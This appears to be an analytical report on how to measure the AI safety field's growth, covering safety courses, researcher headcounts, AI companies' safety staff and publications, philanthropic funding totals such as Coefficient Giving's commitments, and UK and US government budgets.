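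Counting safety modules within AI courses requires week-by-week syllabi, which many lecturers don't publish. Open Syllabus, a nonprofit that collects syllabi from many countries, could supply some of them. Syllabi that are online may not be typical, and coverage is probably better for more recent years. It would be safer to ask the lecturers of a random subsample of AI courses and report how many replied.

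The sample would have to be large. If it contained 1,000 AI courses and 20 were about safety, the estimated share would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. A study that drew a separate random sample each year would need about 3,800 AI courses per year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. Following the same universities should reduce that number, because differences between universities would no longer add noise to the comparison.

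Enrolment and funding data would show whether universities or dedicated AI safety organisations are sustaining the growth in courses. A safety course that fills every year and that the department funds is good evidence that the field has been accepted. A course that exists only while a foundation pays the lecturer's salary should be counted as part of the dedicated organisations' activity until the grant ends and the department decides whether to keep it.

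## Counting safety researchers and what AI companies publish

Counting people avoids one problem with counting papers, because a researcher who splits one result into three papers is still counted once. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work or the same amount divided among several people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, compared with 300 in 2022. It estimated that another 500 were in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, compared with 100 in 2022. No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to have appeared.

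McAleese started with a list of organisations that work on AI safety and used team pages, LinkedIn and published research to estimate how many people at each one work on it. He describes these estimates as intuitive guesses. The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active. He fitted curves to the totals since 2010 and found annual growth of 21% for technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) and about 30% for non-technical ones.

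Sorting the active technical entries by employer shows where these people work. The grouping is approximate because a few small groups could go in more than one row.

| Employer | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, training programmes, start-ups and independent researchers | 332 | 55% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
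| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |

### How fast the headcount has grown

McAleese's 2022 and 2025 estimates are not directly comparable because he changed his method between them. They seem to show that technical safety staff doubled and non-technical staff grew fivefold, but the 2025 list includes organisations that already existed in 2022 and were missing from the earlier count. He also now assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since the year it was founded, whereas in 2022 he assumed that each started with one person and grew steadily.

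Applying the new rule to his 2025 tables raises the figures for 2022 considerably.

| | 2022, as estimated then | 2022, from the 2025 tables | 2025 | Growth within the 2025 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 386 | 604 | 56% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 294 | 489 | 66% |

(The non-technical table adds up to slightly less than the 500 that McAleese reports.)

These lower growth rates are probably underestimates, because the new rule counts the founding of organisations but not hiring at existing ones. Anthropic, for example, is counted as having 40 technical FTEs in every year since its founding in 2021. Technical staff probably grew faster than 56%, but the available figures are not enough to work out how much faster.

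Readers of the post noticed the same problem in the early years. One who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risks from AI, compared with about 50 in the new estimate. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed the error to assuming that staff numbers had stayed constant. Another reader pointed out that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100 between the two posts. He reasoned that if each update finds people who had already been working on safety for years, the current total might need to rise by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that the new rule and the longer list both raised the earlier figures. The reader's objection still stands, because the longer list was what worried him.

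McAleese also notes that the number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag on their Google Scholar profiles grew from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from existing researchers adopting the label.

### Who is missing, and who shouldn't be there

The most serious objection came from a university researcher in technical safety, who said that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and that many others do safety research without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed, giving the example of a language-model researcher who divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category for such people. The critic also suggested that Chinese research institutes and American "responsible AI" centres were missing.

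The conference papers suggest that this gap is large. The number of safety papers in the conference tracker rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, while the technical headcount under McAleese's rule rose only from 522 to 604. Hiring at older organisations would narrow the difference, and some people may have published more. Even so, much of the new work probably came from researchers who aren't on his list.

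Some listed staff work mainly on topics other than AI safety. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with 25 FTEs in the non-technical table, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of advanced AI and the rest covered broader questions of ethics and the humanities. McAleese said he had tried to count only the relevant part of each organisation and offered to lower the figure, but the table still lists 25. He did correct another mistake after a reader found Apart Research, a safety nonprofit, listed twice with 10 and 40 FTEs, and it now has a single entry with 30.

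McAleese lists 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest entries in the count. DSIT (2026), the government department that runs the institute, says in its annual report for 2025–26 that the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the department's year ended six months after McAleese's count and "technical staff" may include engineers who support research without doing it. But if the institute already had 100 technical FTEs in September 2025, correcting its entry would raise the worldwide technical total by about 8%.

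### Safety staff at AI companies

McAleese's figures for the companies are even less certain. He estimates 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how small the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were. McAleese explained that he had based his estimates on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might have underestimated fast-growing companies, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

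A count published six months later was much larger. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

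The two counts must include different jobs, because six months of hiring can't plausibly explain the difference between 15 people at OpenAI and 200. Olson refers to "safety-oriented roles", which could include people who enforce rules against misuse or write policy, as well as researchers. If all 373 did technical work, using her figures would raise McAleese's technical total to about 890 and the companies' share of it from 15% to about 42%. The share of the safety workforce employed by AI companies therefore depends heavily on what counts as a safety job.

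The 3.4% figure is a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of research staff could be much higher.

No headcount yet shows whether safety's share of people working on AI is rising. One of McAleese's readers, relying partly on total employment at the leading companies, estimated that research on making AI more capable was growing 30% to 40% a year. If safety staff grew 21% a year, the ratio of safety staff to that research would fall by 7% to 14% a year. But the reader's estimate mixes researchers with other employees, and McAleese's rule understates hiring at existing safety teams. The comparison is a reason to doubt that safety is catching up in staff, but it can't establish that safety is falling behind.

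### Safety's share of company publications

Publications are another way to see what companies do, and unlike staff lists, they are public. Three studies have counted them, using very different samples.

| Study | Sample | Years | Safety's share | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 16% for companies, 12% for universities | No yearly share stated |
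| Finke | 378 blog posts and papers from three companies | 2016 to 2025, depending on the company | Plotted by company, without stated figures | Up at OpenAI, slightly up at DeepMind, down at Anthropic |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 safety papers from three companies | January 2022 to July 2024 | None, because the sample contains only safety papers | Not measured |

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "fairness" and "evaluation", which kept about half the papers. They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out about two-thirds of those, leaving 1,178. Their broad definition covers bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment.

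Strauss and colleagues split credit for papers with authors at several institutions by where the authors worked. If two of four authors were at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper. The stated shares of 16% for companies and 12% for universities include this adjustment. Without it, 383 of the companies' 2,540 papers are on safety (15%), as are 795 of the universities' 6,899 (about 12%). The "all generative AI" row in their table seems to leave out the safety papers, so dividing the safety row by it would give companies almost 18%.

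The company average mostly reflects Google. After the adjustment, 969 of the roughly 1,527 company papers come from Google DeepMind, a category that also includes Google's other research, and 369 come from Microsoft. OpenAI and Meta have 64 each and Anthropic has 62, so a large change at Anthropic would barely move the average.

Within safety research, Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while their attention to bias declined. The dataset has gaps. OpenAlex, its main source, had no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected those from the company's website. They didn't do the same for Meta. The dataset also seems to be missing an OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations, although it includes an earlier version without the citations.

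Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* is more recent and compares individual companies. In January 2026, he collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. He used Google's Gemini model to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

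Anthropic's falling share surprised Finke most, given its reputation as the safety-minded company. He considered the trend robust, but one reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment website, which Finke hadn't searched. The reader gave 15 examples from a list Claude had generated, including work on detecting lies and on models that pass on hidden traits to other models. Adding them to the sample of 86 could change the trend considerably, especially since most appear to be recent. Finke said he would have to make a second version.

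Finke's comparison between companies is weaker still. DeepMind's index lists research papers, including much scientific work unrelated to chatbots, while the other two samples are blog posts that the companies chose to put on their main sites. Finke cautions that these items aren't equivalent. The uncertainty ranges around his curves also overlap or nearly overlap.

An older study better shows what companies' safety papers are about. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and a preprint server for work at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They sorted the papers by hand and used a language model to check their choices.

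Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and ten were about robustness. Nine tested models for dangerous abilities. Only one used models deliberately trained to misbehave, and none dealt with multi-agent safety or with controlling models that might be misaligned. Later studies can use these counts to track changes in the subjects covered, but not changes in safety's share of company research, because nobody counted the companies' other papers in the same way.

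### Why papers are a poor guide to a company's effort

The secrecy that one of Finke's readers objected to can change safety's share of a company's publications a good deal. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers, 16 of them about safety, and then starts keeping half of its other research secret. It now publishes 16 safety papers and 42 others, so safety's share rises from 16% to 28%.

AI companies may already be publishing selectively. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. They also found a decline at several universities, so company secrecy can't be the whole explanation. But selective publishing could help explain why safety makes up a larger share of companies' papers than of universities' papers.

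Companies also have reasons to withhold safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it makes models more useful as well as safer, so publishing could help competitors. Describing a safeguard in detail might show attackers how to defeat it. Employees may also not want to spend weeks turning an internal result into a paper. Interpretability research is usually harmless to publish but some work on attacks isn't, so the mix of subjects a company publishes may differ from the mix it studies. Finke adds that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have trouble getting resources or permission to publish.

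Much day-to-day safety work would produce few papers even without secrecy. Companies filter harmful requests, watch for misuse and investigate failures in products already in use. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their entire dataset, but that count is a poor guide to how many people at these companies build and run filters.

Companies also publish safety findings in system cards, the reports they release with new models to describe their testing. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and Delaney and colleagues counted only research that companies released as papers. If a company started reporting its tests for dangerous abilities in system cards instead of separate papers, both counts of safety research would fall even if the company ran more tests than before.

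The count would be better if it included system cards and weighted each publication by its number of authors, but it would still miss work that companies never release. Companies could fill much of that gap by reporting each year how many researchers they have and how many of them work mainly on safety, using the same definition every time.

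## Adding up philanthropic funding

Grants pay for much of the safety work outside companies and universities. Totals of philanthropic funding for the same year can differ by a factor of two, even though foundations publish many of their grants, which should make funding easier to count than researchers. The total depends on which grants an analyst includes and how the analyst treats money promised for several years.

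### From $9 million to $111 million

McAleese, who made the headcount discussed above, also collected early funding estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post he last updated in January 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors were early supporters of AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, estimated that effective-altruist sources alone spent about $40 million in 2019. If both figures are right, funding grew at least 4.4-fold in two years. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million, which is too wide a range to tell whether funding fell sharply or kept growing.

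For later years, McAleese added up grants from the public databases of the largest funders. He used a narrow definition of AI safety that excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. On this basis, funding rose by an average of about $13 million a year.

His yearly chart leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, most individual donations and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It also leaves out a 2021 cryptocurrency donation of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit. Including that gift would have made 2021 look like the field's peak year for funding, although the institute could not have spent the money in one year.

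McAleese estimated some of the missing items separately. For companies, he multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. This gave $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. For universities, he settled on about $1 million, but his range ran from $220,000 to $64 million, so we know very little about what universities contribute from their own funds.

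For 2024, he posted these figures in the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*:

| Source | Funding for AI safety, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation programme | $10.0 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0 million |
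| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0 million |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | $3.0 million |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding site | $1.5 million |
| Other | $1.0 million |
| Total | $111.2 million |

Without the National Science Foundation's money, which is mostly public, the total is $101.2 million. Despite the overall rise, combined giving by Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund barely changed between 2023 (about $80 million) and 2024 (about $81 million), because growth at Open Philanthropy made up for a fall at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

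Another reader had earlier projected $189 million for 2024. The projection included $30 million for AI companies' own safety work and $20 million for a British government taskforce, which account for $50 million of the $78 million difference. It also included $30 million for the Future of Life Institute, six times McAleese's figure, though the reader doubted that the institute would spend that much.

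### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends grants for donors to fund. Its recommendations go mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's published totals are much higher than McAleese's.

The wider series below comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the figures for the technical team come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

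| Year | Technical safety, security and field-building | Technical AI safety team alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | – |

Field-building means bringing people into the field, for instance through training programmes and career grants. If the wider series includes all of the technical team's grants, those grants more than tripled in 2025, while the rest of the series grew by about 59%, from $122 million to $194 million.

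Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its chief executive had warned in a March 2026 letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

Changes in how Coefficient Giving works explain part of the jump. It has cut steps from its approval process, and a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety. Most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, also date from 2026. It still regards staff time as its main constraint, so its yearly total partly depends on how fast a few dozen people can investigate proposals.

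### Why two totals for one funder differ by $104 million

McAleese attributes $63.6 million of 2024 funding to Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million of its own funding for that year, 2.6 times as much.

Much of the gap is probably due to scope. McAleese looked for grants to safety research, whereas the larger figure also covers security and field-building. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports roughly $50 million in commitments to technical safety research, close to the $46 million in the later letter. Most of the $168 million must therefore have gone to other work. An introductory AI safety course, for example, could easily be included in one total and not the other.

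Unpublished grants explain a smaller part of the gap. The public database generally omitted money that Open Philanthropy directed for donors other than Good Ventures, which was about 15% of its funds in 2024. If the proportion was the same for AI safety, the database would be missing about $25 million of the $168 million, or roughly a quarter of the gap.

Timing could explain some of the rest. McAleese compiled his table by January 2025, when the database may not yet have included grants from the last months of 2024. An analyst could test this by repeating his search and counting the 2024 grants added since then.

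For 2025, by contrast, published grants from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and its fund for global catastrophic risks seem to add up to about $400 million, more than the $351 million it reports. The catastrophic risks fund may include projects that have little to do with AI. A total from a public database can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which programmes the analyst counts.

### Commitments against yearly spending

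All of Coefficient Giving's totals are commitments, so they include money that grantees will spend in later years. Two of the large grants in its announcement have a stated length, and dividing each amount by the number of years gives a rough annual figure.

| Grantee | Commitment | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million | 3 years | About $23 million |
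| Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned AI | More than $70 million | 2 years | At least $35 million |
| Resolution, a new alignment research organisation | $160 million | Not published | Unknown |

The grants to Epoch and Redwood add at least $138 million to commitments but only about $58 million to average yearly spending. The article *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives Redwood's grant as $36 million, about half of what Coefficient Giving announced. That figure could be one year's funding, although it could also refer to a separate grant.

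Resolution's grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety, but part of it may never be paid. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution would receive between $36 million and $53 million a year if the grant lasted three years, or between $54 million and $80 million a year if it lasted two.

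The difference between commitments and spending becomes large when commitments are growing quickly. Suppose that every Coefficient Giving grant lasts three years, that grantees spend equal amounts each year starting in the year of the award, and that commitments in 2026 come to exactly $1 billion. The grants from 2024 to 2026 would then pay for this much work, in millions of dollars:

| Year of award | Committed | Spent in 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
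|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 56 | 56 | 56 | – | – |
| 2025 | 351 | – | 117 | 117 | 117 | – |
| 2026 | 1,000 | – | – | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| All three | 1,519 | 56 | 173 | 506 | 450 | 333 |

(Spending in 2024 and 2025 would really be higher, because grantees also had money left from earlier awards.)

On these assumptions, grantees spend about half as much in 2026 as Coefficient Giving promises them that year. If Coefficient Giving then stopped making safety grants, commitments would fall from $1 billion to zero in 2027, but spending would fall by only 11%. A chart of commitments therefore exaggerates rises and falls in the amount of work under way. McAleese saw the same effect on a smaller scale in 2021, when Open Philanthropy's total included an $11 million grant meant to last a university centre five years.

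Grantees don't always receive or keep the money they are awarded. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, made about $32 million in safety grants between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later donations. McAleese therefore excluded grants made after 1 August, but warns that his figure could still be too high.

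OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants show how hard it can be to match an announcement to a payment. OpenAI announced the $10 million programme in December 2023, and McAleese counts $9.9 million of it in 2024. But the company's nonprofit paid out only about $7.6 million for all purposes that year, including $1 million for a separate safety fund, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). So at least $3.3 million of the Fast Grants must have come from the company itself or been paid in a different year.

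Even spending is an imperfect guide to how much research a grant buys. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete with AI companies for staff. Epoch's new grant, however, does seem to be paying for expansion. Per year, it is more than 2.6 times Epoch's previous support from Coefficient Giving, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity.

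### The other large funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by far, but several others now make or recommend safety grants worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The figures below come from the funders' own statements, with estimates where a funder has published no total for AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in its published total from January to June, doubled |
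| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess at safety's part of $1 billion |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its stated plan for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The middle of its announced range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | An estimate, since it has published no total |
| Smaller funds | $19 million | $30 million | Various plans and estimates |
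| Total | $154 million | $780 million | |

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Its published total for reducing risks from AI rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, an increase of $177 million in six months. Doubling that increase gives a full-year figure of about $350 million, but this assumes that donors will give as much in the second half of the year. A few very large gifts could have produced the increase, in which case the full-year figure would be well below $350 million.

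The OpenAI Foundation's safety funding is the hardest to estimate. The foundation owned 26% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion. Observer reports that the foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, but health research, jobs and community programmes will receive part of the money. Only its "AI resilience" programme is close to AI safety, and that programme also covers young people's use of AI tools and preparation for natural pandemics. An estimate of $250 million for safety could easily be too high or too low by $100 million.

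In October 2025, the foundation also committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation gave no time frame. Counting the whole sum under 2025 would add about 50 times as much as all other philanthropic funding for AI safety that year, even though most of the $25 billion would go to medicine or be spent far in the future.

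Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, funds work on the misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. It also supports animal welfare and projects on democracy. It plans to give $100 million in 2026. If that total covers all of these causes, the amount for AI safety will be smaller.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It made 89 grants in 2025. It expects to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, so it is the only large funder in the table that doesn't expect clear growth. By McAleese's count, AI safety projects received $13.2 million of the $19.9 million it gave in 2024.

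Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, concentrates on academic research. It made 27 grants in 2025 through a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. Much of its other AI funding aims to speed up AI or put it to good use, so counting its whole AI budget would greatly overstate its spending on safety.

Together, the funders in the table expect to give about five times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for 86% of that increase, and their figures are the least certain.

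### Counting the same dollar twice

A dollar can pass through several organisations before a researcher spends it, and each may include it in its own total. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received about half of its money from Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy gives the fund $2 million and the fund passes it on to researchers, adding up both organisations' grants gives $4 million.

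McAleese avoided this by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy's total. In general, the correction is

net funding = all grants by the funders counted − grants from one of those funders to another

His correction gives the right sum, but it credits the fund with money that Open Philanthropy supplied. To measure dependence on Open Philanthropy, an analyst should count that money under Open Philanthropy instead of the fund. Moving half of the fund's $4 million in 2024 would raise Open Philanthropy's share of the total, excluding the government programme, from 63% to 65%.

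Announcements by grantees create a similar problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for example, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main funders. Adding the $30 million to the funders' own totals would count most of it twice.

FAR.AI's other supporters include CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and the AI Safety Fund, which gets money from AI companies. If Open Philanthropy's money reached FAR.AI through CSET, all three organisations could report it as safety funding.

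New regranting schemes will make the sorting harder. Resolution's $160 million includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers, so some of Coefficient Giving's largest award will reappear as grants from Resolution. Companies also give to shared funds. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, which supports alignment research outside the leading companies. An analyst could count that money either when OpenAI gives it or when The Alignment Project awards it, but not both.

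Regranting by small funds has little effect on the philanthropic total. The smaller funds in the table gave about $19 million in 2025, so even if all of it came from larger funders in the table, removing the duplicates would lower the total by less than 4%. Overlap between Longview and Coefficient Giving matters more, because both advise donors and could each count the same gift.

### How much depends on one funder

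Combining the two sets of figures gives an estimate of Coefficient Giving's share. For 2024, the total for other funders is the sum of their amounts in McAleese's table, excluding the government programme, plus about $30 million for Longview, which he didn't list.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other funders | Total | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $68 million | $236 million | 71% |
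| 2025 | $351 million | $154 million | $505 million | 70% |
| 2026, expected | $1,000 million | $780 million | $1,780 million | 56% |

These totals mix commitments with money that funders moved during the year, and the funders define safety differently. The 2024 total leaves out some funders, including Macroscopic, so the true share that year was probably a little below 71%.

The forecast for 2026 depends mainly on Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. If the foundation gives nothing to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share will be 65%. If Longview also directs no more money after June, the share will be 74%, and concentration will have risen slightly instead of falling.

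Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same concentration. Safety funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it came from about two equally large funders, although at least eight were active. The expected figures for 2026 give about 2.6.

Coefficient Giving advises several donors, so its share of the field's philanthropic funding doesn't all come from one donor. In 2025, it directed over $1 billion across all causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If the split was similar for AI safety, Good Ventures supplied roughly $280 million, or about 55% of that funding.

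Moskovitz and Tuna could keep giving at a high rate for some time. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures at about another $10 billion. But AI safety competes with their other interests, and global health has received the largest share of their donations so far.

The funders also share some financial risks. Forbes India estimates that the couple's stake in Anthropic, which they have moved into a nonprofit vehicle, was worth $500 million in November 2025. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth is tied to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI.

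New donors may increase that exposure, because many would have become rich by working at AI companies. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of safety funding depended on two AI companies going public, and put that funding at $40 billion a year. This figure is a forecast, not a commitment, and is more than 20 times the total expected for 2026. Chen notes that Anthropic has since gone public.

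Chen also asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. An 80% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake to $26 billion, still enough for 26 years of grants at $1 billion a year if the foundation could sell its shares at that price. Donors who had planned to give from newly valuable shares would have much less left to give.

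## Reading government budgets for AI safety

Governments also fund AI safety research, and their funding depends less on the value of AI companies than philanthropic funding does. But budget figures are hard to compare because news reports can present money that officials hope to spend in the same way as money they have already spent.

### From a request to actual spending

Public money usually goes through four stages. A request is the amount a government or agency asks for. An authorisation is a law that sets up or continues a programme, often with a suggested limit on its funding, but it supplies no money. An appropriation is the law that supplies the money. Spending is what the agency pays out, which may be less than the appropriation or come in a later year.

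| Stage | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The president's yearly budget proposal | Departments' bids to the Treasury, mostly private |
| Authorisation | A law that defines a programme and often names yearly sums | Seldom needed for a unit inside a department, since ministers can create one themselves |
| Appropriation | A yearly act of Congress, with a written statement on how to divide the money | Parliament's vote on each department's total |
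| Spending | Agency accounts | Departments' annual reports and accounts |

Most British figures come from Treasury announcements, which come after a department requests money and before Parliament votes on it. A government with a majority can expect Parliament to approve its plans, so these announcements are usually a good guide to what a department will receive.

American budget requests are a much weaker guide to actual spending. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 57%. The bill Congress agreed on gave it $8.8 billion, about 3% less than the previous year's $9.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

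Budget requests can also overstate actual funding. In March 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American AI safety institute, requested an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. Congress instead extended its 2024 funding arrangements until the end of September 2025, as the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) noted in a letter to House appropriators. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging the House to fund NIST's AI work in full, but that is lobbying for an appropriation and does not belong in a budget series.

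An appropriation can also differ from what an agency spends. The timeline in *NIST Budget Update*, which Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026, includes a review of NIST's spending plan by the executive branch. The president can also attempt a "pocket rescission", proposing to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress acts. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reports that Senator Patty Murray regretted that a funding deal that August did not limit this practice.

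### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute now reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The £100 million was start-up money with no fixed yearly rate, so a chart that plots it at 2023 and £66 million at 2026 would show a cut of a third that may not have happened.

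A figure of £240 million, reported in 2025, is unconfirmed and harder to interpret. That year's Spending Review set most day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and investment budgets for four. Over three years, £240 million would be £80 million a year, up from £66 million, while over four it would be £60 million a year, a small cut. The £240 million probably includes the institute's existing funding, so adding £66 million a year to it could count the same money twice.

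The latest increase is better documented, but the details are still incomplete. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the institute as part of the autumn Budget, without saying how many years it covers. It does give a period for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects.

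The table shows what the £120 million would mean over different periods if the £66 million continued unchanged.

| Period | Extra money per year | Institute's yearly total | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £120 million | £186 million | 182% |
| 3 years | £40 million | £106 million | 61% |
| 4 years | £30 million | £96 million | 45% |

The £120 million seems more likely to cover three or four years than one, since the institute would struggle to nearly triple its spending in a year. Plotting the full amount against a single year is a guess until the department publishes yearly figures.

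The institute also has resources outside its budget. Its website lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but that figure is the cost of national machines that other researchers also use. Adding it to the £66 million would make the institute look nearly 24 times as large. A fairer measure would be the market price of the computing time it uses.

### What else the October Budget paid for

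The institute's £120 million is less than a third of the money the government put under the heading of AI security. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, lists the whole group, whose four main items add up to £415 million.

| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats, partly with AI, and developing medical countermeasures |
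| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems and studying their risks |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in national infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents for cyber defence |

Three of the four items mainly use AI to protect people from other threats, some of which AI may make worse. ETO's definition of AI safety research excludes most work of this kind because the work doesn't make AI systems themselves behave better. It could still reduce the harm that AI causes. For example, a laboratory that detects an engineered virus early is useful whether or not a chatbot helped someone design it. An analyst who includes such defences should report them separately, because the £415 million and £120 million figures measure different things.

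The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are donating this access, so the credits count as neither public funding nor cash donations.

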